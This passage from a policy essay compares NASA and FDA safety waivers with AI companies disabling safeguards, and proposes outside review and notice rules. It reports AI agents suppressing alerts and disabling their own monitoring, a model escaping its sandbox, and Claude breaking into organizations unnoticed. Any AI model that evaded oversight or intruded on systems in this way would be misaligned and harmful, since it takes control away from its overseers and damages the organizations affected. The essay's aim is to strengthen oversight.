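| The loss of Columbia | More than ten years for over a third of NASA's most serious waivers | All shuttle waivers, while the fleet was grounded |

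People tend to fix the arrangement that failed and leave similar ones alone. After July, OpenAI concentrated on training and evaluations. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal deployment had been able to suppress alerts and disable their monitoring. The September escape showed that OpenAI's network monitoring had a gap even in training.

The Columbia accident led to a broader review, partly because NASA could not fly until it had dealt with the accident. NASA had also reviewed its most serious hazards after Challenger, but the neglected waivers of 2003 show that the effort did not last. An incident draws attention only for a while, so something else has to keep the reviews going.

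Waiting for incidents also means that somebody gets hurt first, and that an exemption may last for years if its failures are hard to see. Two of the three organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed. With Makena, the FDA did not have to rely on incidents, because it had ordered a trial in advance. Without the trial, a doctor whose patient gave birth early could not have known whether the drug had failed in that case or did not work at all.

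An AI company could treat another company's incident as a trigger in the same way. When OpenAI announced its attack, Lindqvist could have given everyone running a model without its usual safeguards a week to show that the same thing could not happen to them. Anyone who missed the deadline would have had to turn the safeguards back on. The rule would be annoying when the incident was irrelevant, but checking a test machine's internet connection takes minutes.

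### Delay, expertise and secrets

Companies can reasonably object that outside review is slow. The FDA created accelerated approval because people with serious illnesses could not wait years for a full trial, and an AI company that has to wait a month to test a model without its classifier won't know during that month what the model can do. But an outsider does not have to approve every exemption in advance. A rule like the one for airlines' repair extensions, which requires notice to the regulator within 24 hours, would let Hanley start on time and still give someone outside the company a chance to stop her.

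Expertise is a harder problem. California sends its summaries to an office that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, and few of the office's staff are likely to know how an AI model escapes from a sandbox. Even METR and Redwood's specialists needed three visits and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. A regulator can hire experts or, as the FDA did with Makena, convene a panel of them. An inspector can also check whether an exemption has an owner and an end date, or watch someone confirm that the classifier is back on, without understanding the model's reasoning.

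Disclosure can do harm, because a public list of switched-off safeguards would help attackers. SB 53 addresses this by keeping summaries of internal risk out of public records and letting companies redact what they publish. A company must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. This is better than allowing unexplained redactions, but the public still has to rely on officials who may not read the summaries closely. Confidential review can also become a formality, as when Congress kept renewing Section 215 of the Patriot Act while the phone program was secret. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymized annual reports on the critical incidents it has reviewed, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not appear in them unless the definition of a critical incident changes.

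Lindqvist can avoid some of these problems by choosing an outside investigator before anything goes wrong. The contract should list the logs the investigator will receive and how soon, and let the investigator choose which dates to examine. The company could still redact secrets, but the investigator should be free to say publicly that something important is missing. If the logs are late, the safeguard goes back on until they arrive.
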